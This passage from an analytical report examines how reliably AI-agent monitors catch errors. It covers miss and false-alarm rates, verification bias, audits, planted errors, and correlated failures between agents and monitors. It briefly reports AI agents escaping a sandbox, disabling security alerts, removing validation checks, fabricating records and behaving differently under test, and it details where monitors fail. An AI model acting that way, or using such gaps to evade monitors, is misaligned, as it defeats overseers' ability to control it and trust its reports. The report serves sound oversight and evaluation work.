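| Chance of error after a clean verdict | 0.38% | 0.89% |
| **Base rate 0.1%:** wrong actions passed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Chance of error after a clean verdict | 0.007% | 0.017% |

At a base rate of 5%, the second stage lets 52 more errors through and prevents 770 false alarms, about 15 for each extra missed error. At a base rate of 0.1%, it prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra missed error. Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. If a missed error is as bad as 100 false alarms, the company should use only the first stage at the 5% base rate and both stages at 0.1%. The setting that best balances missed errors against false alarms for the company may not be the one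 that makes a clean verdict the strongest evidence that an action is correct.

The 17% miss rate is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The sample therefore excludes errors that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well miss those more often.

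In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fuller record could in principle let a monitor detect more, but Anthropic found that adding the agent's own messages and the tools' outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

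### The same classifier in easier and harder tests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. The test software showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. All the testers had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code, which may have made them careless. The article gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, so the 89% can't be used in the evidence formula by itself.

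Human approval would have added little to the classifier here. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped 6.

A stress test with vaguer instructions gave a very different result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on routine jobs such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, with authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Claude Opus labelled the agent's 253 actions, with some human checking. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the 142 wrong actions and blocked 19.8% of the 111 correct ones. About 56% of the actions it allowed were wrong, the same share as among all actions, so in this test its approval was no evidence that an action was correct.

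Some of those misses occurred because auto mode allows certain actions, such as edits to files inside the project, without running the classifier. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier. Of the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the wrong ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

As BestHub points out, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The scenarios deliberately focus on what the user had authorised, which is where Anthropic had found most of the classifier's mistakes. So how much a company can rely on the classifier's approval of an action depends partly on how clearly its staff write their instructions.

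### What a guaranteed false-alarm rate leaves open

Some monitors have a mathematical guarantee about their error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that raises an alarm when a safety score first falls below a threshold as a model writes. The threshold is the highest value at which the monitor flags no more than, say, 30% of the correct examples in a labelled sample, with a small adjustment for sample size. If future cases resemble the examples, the false-alarm rate stays below 30% on average. A stricter version makes this hold for all but a chosen small fraction of possible sets of labelled examples.

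This calculation doesn't use the wrong examples. The guarantee would hold even if the safety score were a random number, in which case the monitor would flag 30% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The guarantee doesn't cover how many errors the monitor catches, which depends on how well the score separates wrong outputs from correct ones.

Schirmer and colleagues compare two scores for detecting wrong solutions to maths problems by Mistral-7B, a small language model. One score came from a separate model trained to check each step of the reasoning. The other was Mistral's own confidence in the words it produced, which takes very little computation. Under the same guarantee, which limited false alarms to about 30%, the first score caught over 90% of wrong solutions and the second about 50%. Mistral gets 74% of the problems wrong. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 30%, a solution that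 passes the first check has at most about a 29% chance of being wrong, and one that passes the second has about a 67% chance.

The same method can guarantee a maximum miss rate instead, if the company calibrates on known errors. The method then doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, which was high in the maths test whenever the permitted miss rate was low. A lower permitted miss rate also requires more known errors, at least 1/ε − 1 for a rate of ε, even if the monitor catches every one. If 5% of an agent's actions are wrong and the company wants at most one error in 10,000 unflagged actions, it needs a miss rate of about 0.18%, as calculated earlier. It would have to collect about 550 known errors, and more if the monitor missed any of them.

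### Code reviewers and newer agents

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer as one monitor among several. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that it reviews every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Both percentages cover only the comments it made, so a reviewer that scored 100% on both could still miss most bugs.

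ZenML also reports that OpenAI tuned the reviewer for precision (the share of its comments that are right) over recall (the share of bugs it catches), to keep developers' trust. That is reasonable for a tool whose advice people can ignore, but it makes a lack of comments weaker evidence that the code is correct. Measuring how many bugs a reviewer misses requires code with known bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes such tests of an earlier code critic, using bugs that people had inserted or already found. When the critic searched more aggressively, it missed fewer bugs but invented more.

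OpenAI's Auto-review, introduced in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026), is for agents that run commands. It uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic, which sells a competing product, commissioned and published a later evaluation in which Trajectory Labs tested Auto-review on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. The attacks used hostile text in a web page or tool output to redirect the agent. They succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the agent had full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review. If the reviewer was the only difference, it stopped roughly 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

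In the same evaluation, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the classifier's miss rate. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so 720 attempts would probably have produced at most one success even without a monitor.

### Which errors monitors catch, and whether stronger ones help

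The next table applies the evidence formula to measured rates, starting from a 5% chance of error in every row. Some tests counted individual actions and others counted whole runs, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Error | Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of error after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager coding actions | Auto mode, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
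| Coding actions under vague instructions | Auto mode | 81% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| False success | Advani's classifier, flagging 10% of runs | 28% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| False success | Best model judge, flagging 10% of runs | 87% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Wrong but valid argument | Gurram's failed-call rule | 97% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Wrong maths solution | Trained step checker | under 10% | 30% | under 0.8% |
| Wrong maths solution | The model's own confidence | about 50% | 30% | 3.6% |

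Monitors do best when the error is visible in the action itself, such as a command that deletes a database or a function with a known security flaw. They do much worse when the action looks normal and is wrong only because of facts it doesn't show, such as which city the user asked about, what the user had agreed to, or whether the refund reached the database. For an airline, most unintentional mistakes are probably of this second kind.

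Training a monitor for a particular kind of error often helps a lot. Advani's classifiers, Yang and colleagues' insecure-code monitor and the maths step checker were all trained this way. Schirmer and colleagues found the same with harmful text, where a checker trained on similar examples caught nearly everything and a general-purpose one stayed below 80%. But Advani's classifiers lost much of their advantage in a new domain, and the insecure-code monitor became worse at catching other errors. This kind of training therefore works best for errors a company already knows how to find.

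The evidence is mixed on whether more capable general-purpose monitors miss fewer wrong actions. In AutoMonitor-Bench, proprietary models usually missed less than open ones, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering missed much less than the version that doesn't. In Advani's test, the reasoning models were no better than the others. Giving a monitor more information about the agent's environment may help as much as using a stronger model. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by telling it things like whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic says these figures don't estimate the rate in real use.

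Many of the general-purpose judges in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. A current model might catch many more false successes in the same records.

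## How a monitor's miss rate is estimated in live use

In live use, unlike in a test, nobody knows in advance which actions are wrong. If people check all 875 flagged actions in the running example, they will find the 400 errors that the monitor caught. The other 100 errors are among the 9,125 actions that the monitor judged clean, and nothing in its output distinguishes them from the correct actions.

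The company therefore needs another source of information about errors. It can wait for people to complain, check some unflagged actions, plant errors, or run the monitor on known incidents. These methods can give very different recall figures for the same monitor.

### Errors that come to light by themselves

Suppose an agent makes 500 errors, the monitor flags 400 of them, and users report 20 of the 100 it missed. The company then knows of 420 errors, so the monitor's recall appears to be about 95%. Its actual recall is 80%, because the other 80 missed errors are counted as correct actions when nobody checks them. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive examination mainly to patients who tested positive, so most of the illness the test missed is never recorded.

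| True recall | Apparent recall if users report 20% of misses | Apparent recall if users report 5% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% |

This bias inflates apparent recall most for bad monitors. Apparent recall also rises when users report fewer errors, so a company could raise its monitor's figure by hiding the complaints form. If users report nothing, any monitor that catches at least one error has an apparent recall of 100%.

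The company can get a sound estimate of recall by counting only the errors that passengers report, including any that the monitor also flagged. Suppose passengers report 20% of all errors, whether or not the monitor flagged them, and their reports cover 80 flagged errors and 20 missed ones. The monitor flagged 80 of those 100, which gives the correct recall of 80%. This method fails if the company corrects flagged refunds before passengers notice the errors, because passengers will then report only the misses and the estimated recall will be zero.

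OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind. According to GovAI, the company reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose again that there are 400 easy errors, which the monitor catches 98% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it catches 8% of the time. If employees report 25 errors, all easy, there is a 60% chance that the monitor flagged all 25, even though it misses a fifth of errors overall.

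Having few reports also makes the estimate imprecise. Even if employees noticed easy and hard errors equally often, finding that the monitor had flagged all ten of ten reported errors would only show, with 95% confidence, that its recall is above 74%.

### Two monitors and the errors that neither finds

Biologists use a similar calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. With two monitors, A and B, the formula is

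total errors ≈ errors A found × errors B found / errors both found

Suppose monitor A finds 400 of 500 errors, monitor B finds 300, and people confirm that all of these are real errors. If the monitors' misses are independent, both find 240 of the same errors, and the formula gives 400 × 300/240 = 500. The company has seen 460 different errors and can infer that about 40 more escaped both monitors.

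Suppose instead that the errors are the 400 easy and 100 hard ones, and that B catches 73% of the easy errors and 8% of the hard ones. B still finds 300 in total, but most of what either monitor finds is easy, so they have about 287 errors in common. The formula then gives a total of about 418 errors. The monitors have found 413 between them, so the company would conclude that about 5 remain, when 87 do. It would also estimate A's recall at 96%.

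Errors that both monitors tend to miss lower the estimate because they are mostly absent from all three numbers in the formula. In the extreme case, two copies of a monitor that always agree would find the same 400 errors, and the formula would give a total of 400. Monitors that specialise in different errors raise the estimate. If A and B had only 220 errors in common, the formula would give 545.

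Errors that both monitors miss are probably the more common problem when both read the same record. If a bank rejects a refund and the rejection never reaches the record, neither monitor can find it. A second source works better if it gets its information elsewhere, as the airline's monthly comparison of its books with the bank's does. User reports can also be the second source. If A flagged 400 errors, and 80 of 100 user reports are about errors A had flagged, the estimated total is 400 × 100/80 = 500 errors.

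### Checking a random sample of clean verdicts

The company can check a random sample of unflagged actions instead of waiting for errors to surface. A 5% sample of the 9,125 unflagged actions is 456, which will contain about 5 errors. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of about 100 missed errors, which puts recall at about 80%.

The estimate is imprecise, though, because the audit found only 5 errors in 456 checks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 to 232 missed errors, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 63% to 93%. At ten minutes per check, the audit takes one person about two weeks. Ten such audits would find about 50 errors and narrow the recall range to about 75% to 84%, provided that neither the agent nor the monitor changed in the meantime.

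The same audit is better at estimating the chance that an action with a clean verdict is wrong. It found 5 errors in 456 such actions, or 1.1%, with a range of about 0.4% to 2.5%. The company can make this estimate without knowing the recall, the base rate or the false-alarm rate. It also learns that the agent's overall error rate is between about 4.3% and 6.3%, because most of the errors were flagged and people have already confirmed them.

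Audits work poorly when errors are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches 8 of 10 errors and misses the other 2, which are among about 9,493 clean verdicts. An audit of 5% of those verdicts would find neither missed error about nine times out of ten. That result would be compatible with up to 60 missed errors, so recall could be anywhere from about 12% to 100%. To find 5 missed errors, people would have to check about 24,000 clean verdicts, roughly two years' work for one person.

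The calculation also assumes that the checkers are always right. If they wrongly reject 1% of the correct actions among the 456, they will count about 9.5 errors instead of 5, and the estimated recall will be 68%. If they read only the record, they will miss errors that the record doesn't show, and the estimated recall will be too high. Careful checkers can also agree with one another and still be wrong, as Gurram's labellers sometimes were.

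### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI does something close to a random audit when it sends its language-model reviewer a random 5% of what the activation probes don't flag.

Suppose that 100,000 actions include 5,000 errors and that the probes flag 4,500 of them. A random 5% sample would include about 25 of the 500 missed errors. If the reviewer flags 20 of these, scaling up gives an estimate of 400 missed errors. If errors that are hard for the probes are also hard for the reviewer, it might flag only 5, and the estimate falls to 100. In that case, if the reviewer flags 80% of the errors the probes catch, or 3,600, the probes' estimated recall is 3,600 out of 3,700, or 97%, although their true recall is 90%. OpenAI can use the sample to estimate how many errors the probes miss and the reviewer would catch. As with the two monitors, it can't estimate how many errors both miss.

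The 5% sample doesn't measure the reviewer's own miss rate. To measure that, somebody would have to use a more thorough method to check a random sample of what the reviewer passed. This matters most for the sensitive traffic that NDTV Profit says skips the probes. OpenAI says it evaluates the system partly through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic.

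### Planted errors

When testers plant errors, they know how many there are and can calculate the share a monitor misses. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes how the company inserts failures into real coding-agent records from production use and public datasets. The failures come from a library of more than 40 descriptions, some based on real incidents and others on theoretical concerns such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. The labels are only approximately right, but Apollo can put far more time and computing power into them than a monitor could use in deployment, for example by combining many monitors or using tools to check intermediate claims.

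Planting errors gives a precise estimate of recall from relatively few cases. If a monitor catches 160 of 200 planted errors, its recall on that kind of error is probably between 74% and 85%, a much narrower range than the audit of 456 actions gave. Planting also works for errors that are too rare to find by sampling, such as a "rogue internal deployment", in which a model operates inside the company but outside its control. monika_j and Hobbhahn, who are at Apollo, want outside evaluators to test whether a developer's monitors would detect one.

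The result applies to live use only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. The example monitor, whose true recall is 80%, would score 98% if the company planted only easy errors and 53% if it planted equal numbers of easy and hard ones. The company can't simply match the real mix, because it mostly knows about the errors that its monitor or its users found. Planted errors also leave out failures that nobody has thought of.

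Inserted errors may also leave accidental clues. If the software changes a booking number in one tool call but not in a later message, the monitor may notice the mismatch without recognising the mistake. Reviewers sometimes miss such clues. For example, two frontier models approved Xu's biased pairs of values.

Researchers sometimes check tests for misalignment by planting misbehaviour in similar models and seeing whether the tests find it. A Redwood Research blog post argues that current exercises of this kind don't strongly support the claim that the tests would catch the actual model if it were misaligned. A monitor's failure to catch planted errors is stronger evidence than its success, since a monitor that misses a simple planted error will probably miss similar real ones.

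The estimated miss rate also depends on where in the system a company plants synthetic attacks, which are records written to show the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records but not how many reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard some of them.

An error planted in the live system would test all of these stages together and could also reveal faults unrelated to the monitor's judgement. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that an OpenAI user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. A test of the monitor by itself would have given the same score before and after the alerts were turned off.

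### Replaying a known incident

A company can also run its current monitors on the records of a past incident. OpenAI did this with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation.

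The replay is a reasonable check that OpenAI has fixed a known gap. It is a very weak estimate of recall, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any recall above 5%. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this incident, which gave the monitors an advantage they won't have with a new kind of failure. A fairer test would use only incidents withheld from the people who tune the monitors.

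Replaying past incidents reintroduces verification bias, because only discovered incidents can be replayed, and these are likely to be more conspicuous than the undiscovered ones. A replay also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert. In June, OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert.

The sandbox escape that OpenAI's monitors caught in September is better evidence than the replay because it was a new event in live use. But as with the 400 errors, the company knows about it from its own flags. If the monitors had missed a similar escape, there might be no report of it.

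OpenAI has tested different monitors on its collection of recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Those built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the difference arose because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. Such a test measures a model and its instructions together, so a company that replaces either needs to run it again.

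### From a share of flags to an error rate

Companies often want the recall figure so that they can work out how many mistakes their agent makes. If nobody checks the flags, they can use the correction by Rogan and Gladen, which Lee and colleagues apply to accuracy. Written for errors, it is

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The example monitor flags 8.75% of all actions. The next table shows the error rates that this flag rate implies under different assumptions about the monitor.

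| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 4% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 6% | 3.7% |

A company that believed the biased recall of 95% would estimate its agent's error rate at 4.2% instead of 5%. A mistake of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would distort the estimate more, because more than half of all flags are false alarms. People can remove the false-alarm error by checking the flags. The company then divides the share of confirmed errors, 4%, by the recall, but the recall is still uncertain, and the estimate is 5% if recall is 80% and 6.7% if it is 60%.

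A change in the share of actions flagged is just as ambiguous. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning to identify new behaviours and regressions. If the share flagged rises from 8.75% to 10%, the agent's error rate may have risen to 6.7%, or the monitor's false-alarm rate may have risen to 6.3% while the agent stayed the same. Checking a sample of the flagged actions would distinguish between these. If the share falls, the agent may be making fewer mistakes or mistakes that are harder to recognise. To find out which, the company would have to check actions the monitor passed.

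### What OpenAI's measures of alignment can show

In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it measures alignment, and they have much the same limits as the methods for evaluating monitors. Fixed test suites let it compare models and notice when a known problem returns, but they cover only the failures and settings that someone chose to include. Observations from training and deployment cover a wider range of tasks.

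OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. The results depend on the auditors' access and resources, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, and don't show how often failures happen in real use. An audit can therefore show that the monitors missed a failure, but it doesn't give their miss rate.

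Models may also behave differently in a fixed test if they recognise it. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real cases from anonymised Codex logs. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being evaluated appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

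The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

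The test underestimated every model, but the models that did better in it also tended to do better in production. The study was about agents, but a monitor built on a language model may also react to signs that a record is artificial. If so, planted errors could still help in choosing the better of two monitors, even when the measured recall is wrong for both. Realistic records are hard to produce. OpenAI found that models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses even when the conversation is real. Newer models may also recognize an environment as artificial when older models did not.

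### What companies disclose

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's offline monitoring works overall from what the two companies have published. It makes five recommendations:

1. Report the share of model outputs that monitors review, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
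4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a misaligned model might really carry out.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough end-to-end detection rate. The fifth recommendation is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a company can't publish realistic attacks in detail without helping people or models evade its monitors. The company could instead let outside researchers inspect the attacks privately, or have them write new ones.

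Anthropic's sampling rates and OpenAI's November statement about its coverage, both disclosed since then, partly meet the first recommendation. On the second, OpenAI's October description of its monitors gives no detection rates. It includes response times, but only for the cases that the monitors detected, so the average can look excellent however many attacks the monitors miss.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, adopted in September, says the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. These reports are useful for building replays and planted errors. The number of reports doesn't measure how often models misbehave, because better detection would also increase it.

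Outside evaluators may eventually supply some of the missing figures. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one of which will cover whether misconduct would be detectable. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

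Apollo's access includes the monitoring systems, the behaviour they flagged, and computing power for its own tests. To estimate how much the monitors miss in live use, Apollo would also need a random sample of the work they did not flag.

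## Why an agent's mistakes tend to be the ones its monitor misses

A monitor's recall is the share of errors it catches in some sample. The errors an agent makes in live use may be much harder to catch than those in the sample, for two main reasons. Agents and monitors are often similar language models, so what misleads one tends to mislead the other. Companies also train agents, or have them redo their work, until a monitor approves the result, which removes the errors the monitor can recognise and leaves the rest.

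### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers review the same actions. The first misses a share m₁ of the wrong ones, and the second misses a share m₂. If their misses are independent, as the simplest use of the evidence formula assumes, both miss m₁ × m₂. In general,

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if knowing that one checker missed an error doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if they always miss the same errors.

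The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the share of mistakes that both miss, minus the product of their miss rates, m₁m₂. The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two monitors each miss 20% of wrong actions, both miss 4% of them when their misses are independent and 12% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5. In the running example, 500 of 10,000 actions are wrong, and one monitor passes 100 of those 500. Adding a second monitor would cut this to 20 if its misses were independent of the first's, but only to 60 if ρ were 0.5. An action that both monitors pass would then have about a 0.7% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.23% in the independent case.

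Two monitors can have strongly correlated misses even if neither influences the other. In the earlier example, a monitor catches 98% of 400 easy errors and 8% of 100 hard ones. Two such monitors both miss the same 85 or so of the 500 errors, or 17%. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is therefore about 0.8, entirely because the hard errors are hard for both.

A weaker monitor can be the better second check if its misses are less correlated with the first monitor's. If the first monitor misses 20% of errors, adding a second that misses 40%, independently of the first, leaves 8% that both miss. Adding one that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 12%.

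The formula also applies to an agent and its monitor. Suppose the monitor solves each task itself and flags the agent's answer if the two differ, and that each gets 5% of tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, the monitor is wrong on only 5% of the tasks that the agent gets wrong. If ρ is 0.5, it is wrong on 52.5% of them. The monitor misses the agent's error when both give the same wrong answer.

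### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. This makes failures much rarer if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

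Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

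Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, a figure derived from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped much more than this total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from California, failed 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely have had none in common. If a company had used version 20 to check version 8, the checker would have been right on 99.9% of tests overall but wrong on every test that version 8 failed.

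Versions 3 and 20 failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures was only 0.22, but when failures are rare, even a modest correlation can account for nearly all the joint failures.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Several students had the same gaps, so working separately did not prevent the shared faults.

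This was one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs, and using more versions might still achieve the required reliability. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

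The other main objection to the method used to be its cost. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Whether this works depends on how much language models differ in the mistakes they make.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The second covered 349 models, and its questions mostly had ten options. When two models were both wrong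 there, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

In the earlier example, where the monitor works out its own answers, it would miss about 32% of the agent's errors if its errors and the agent's had a correlation of 0.5 and the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. It would miss less than 2% if their errors were independent and their wrong answers were random.

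Using a different company's model as the monitor seems to help only a little. In the first dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer. Accuracy made a larger difference, with two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing about 74% of the time. In the second dataset, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

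Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the effect of accuracy. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and the test will count this as a shared error. Such mistakes can't easily explain why models from the same developer agree more, and they would not affect a monitor in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, with each judge marking other models' answers against its own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they shared. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A monitor weaker than its agent could therefore raise false alarms about some of the agent's best work and still pass the errors they share.

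For *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting, in which nine models judged free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged, adjusting for agreement by chance. Chance agreement can be high, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

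Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this is legitimate, because more accurate models tend both to deserve higher scores and to resemble a capable judge. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

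Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, replacing an agent and its monitor with more capable models will reduce errors but raise the share that the monitor misses.

Most of the models in both studies are now old, but a more recent test found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote discarded the right answer whenever only a minority gave it. A company with several monitors could instead send an action to a person whenever any monitor flags it. The company would then miss only the errors that every monitor misses, but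 it would also have to deal with every monitor's false alarms.

These are all exam questions, whose wrong options are often chosen to be tempting. Models may agree less about open-ended work, where there are more ways to be wrong. But a monitor usually sees what the agent did before forming its own judgment, which could make it more likely to accept the agent's mistake.

### Retrying until the monitor approves

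Knight and Leveson suggest another possible reason why so many faults were shared. Compilers and tests may tend to catch faults unique to one program, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. Similarly, when an agent has to satisfy a monitor before its work counts as finished, the mistakes that remain can be disproportionately those the monitor misses.

Suppose an agent can't do a certain task, so every attempt is wrong, and its monitor passes a wrong attempt 20% of the time. If the agent tries again after each flag, and the verdicts are independent, the chance that a wrong attempt passes within five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The monitor still catches 80% of wrong attempts, but it prevents a wrong result in only about 33% of such tasks.

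The next table applies this to 10,000 tasks. The agent always fails at 500 of them and always succeeds at the others, and the monitor has its usual false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | One try | Up to five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results approved | 100 | 336 |
| Correct results approved | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Tasks still flagged at the end | 875 | 164 |
| Chance of error after approval | 1.1% | 3.4% |

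Retries make the flag count look much better because they clear nearly all the false alarms, but they also make an approved result three times as likely to be wrong. A company that keeps only the final attempts would not see this increase in its records.

Retrying does harm when the agent keeps getting the same task wrong. If every attempt at every task instead had the same 5% chance of being wrong, 1.1% of approved results would be wrong however many tries the agent got, because the attempt after a flag would usually be correct.

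Verdicts on repeated attempts may also not be independent. If each of the 500 impossible tasks always leads to the same kind of error, with 400 easy to catch and 100 hard, then about 38 of the easy errors and all 100 hard ones pass within five tries. That is 28% of the tasks, compared with 67% if the verdicts were independent.

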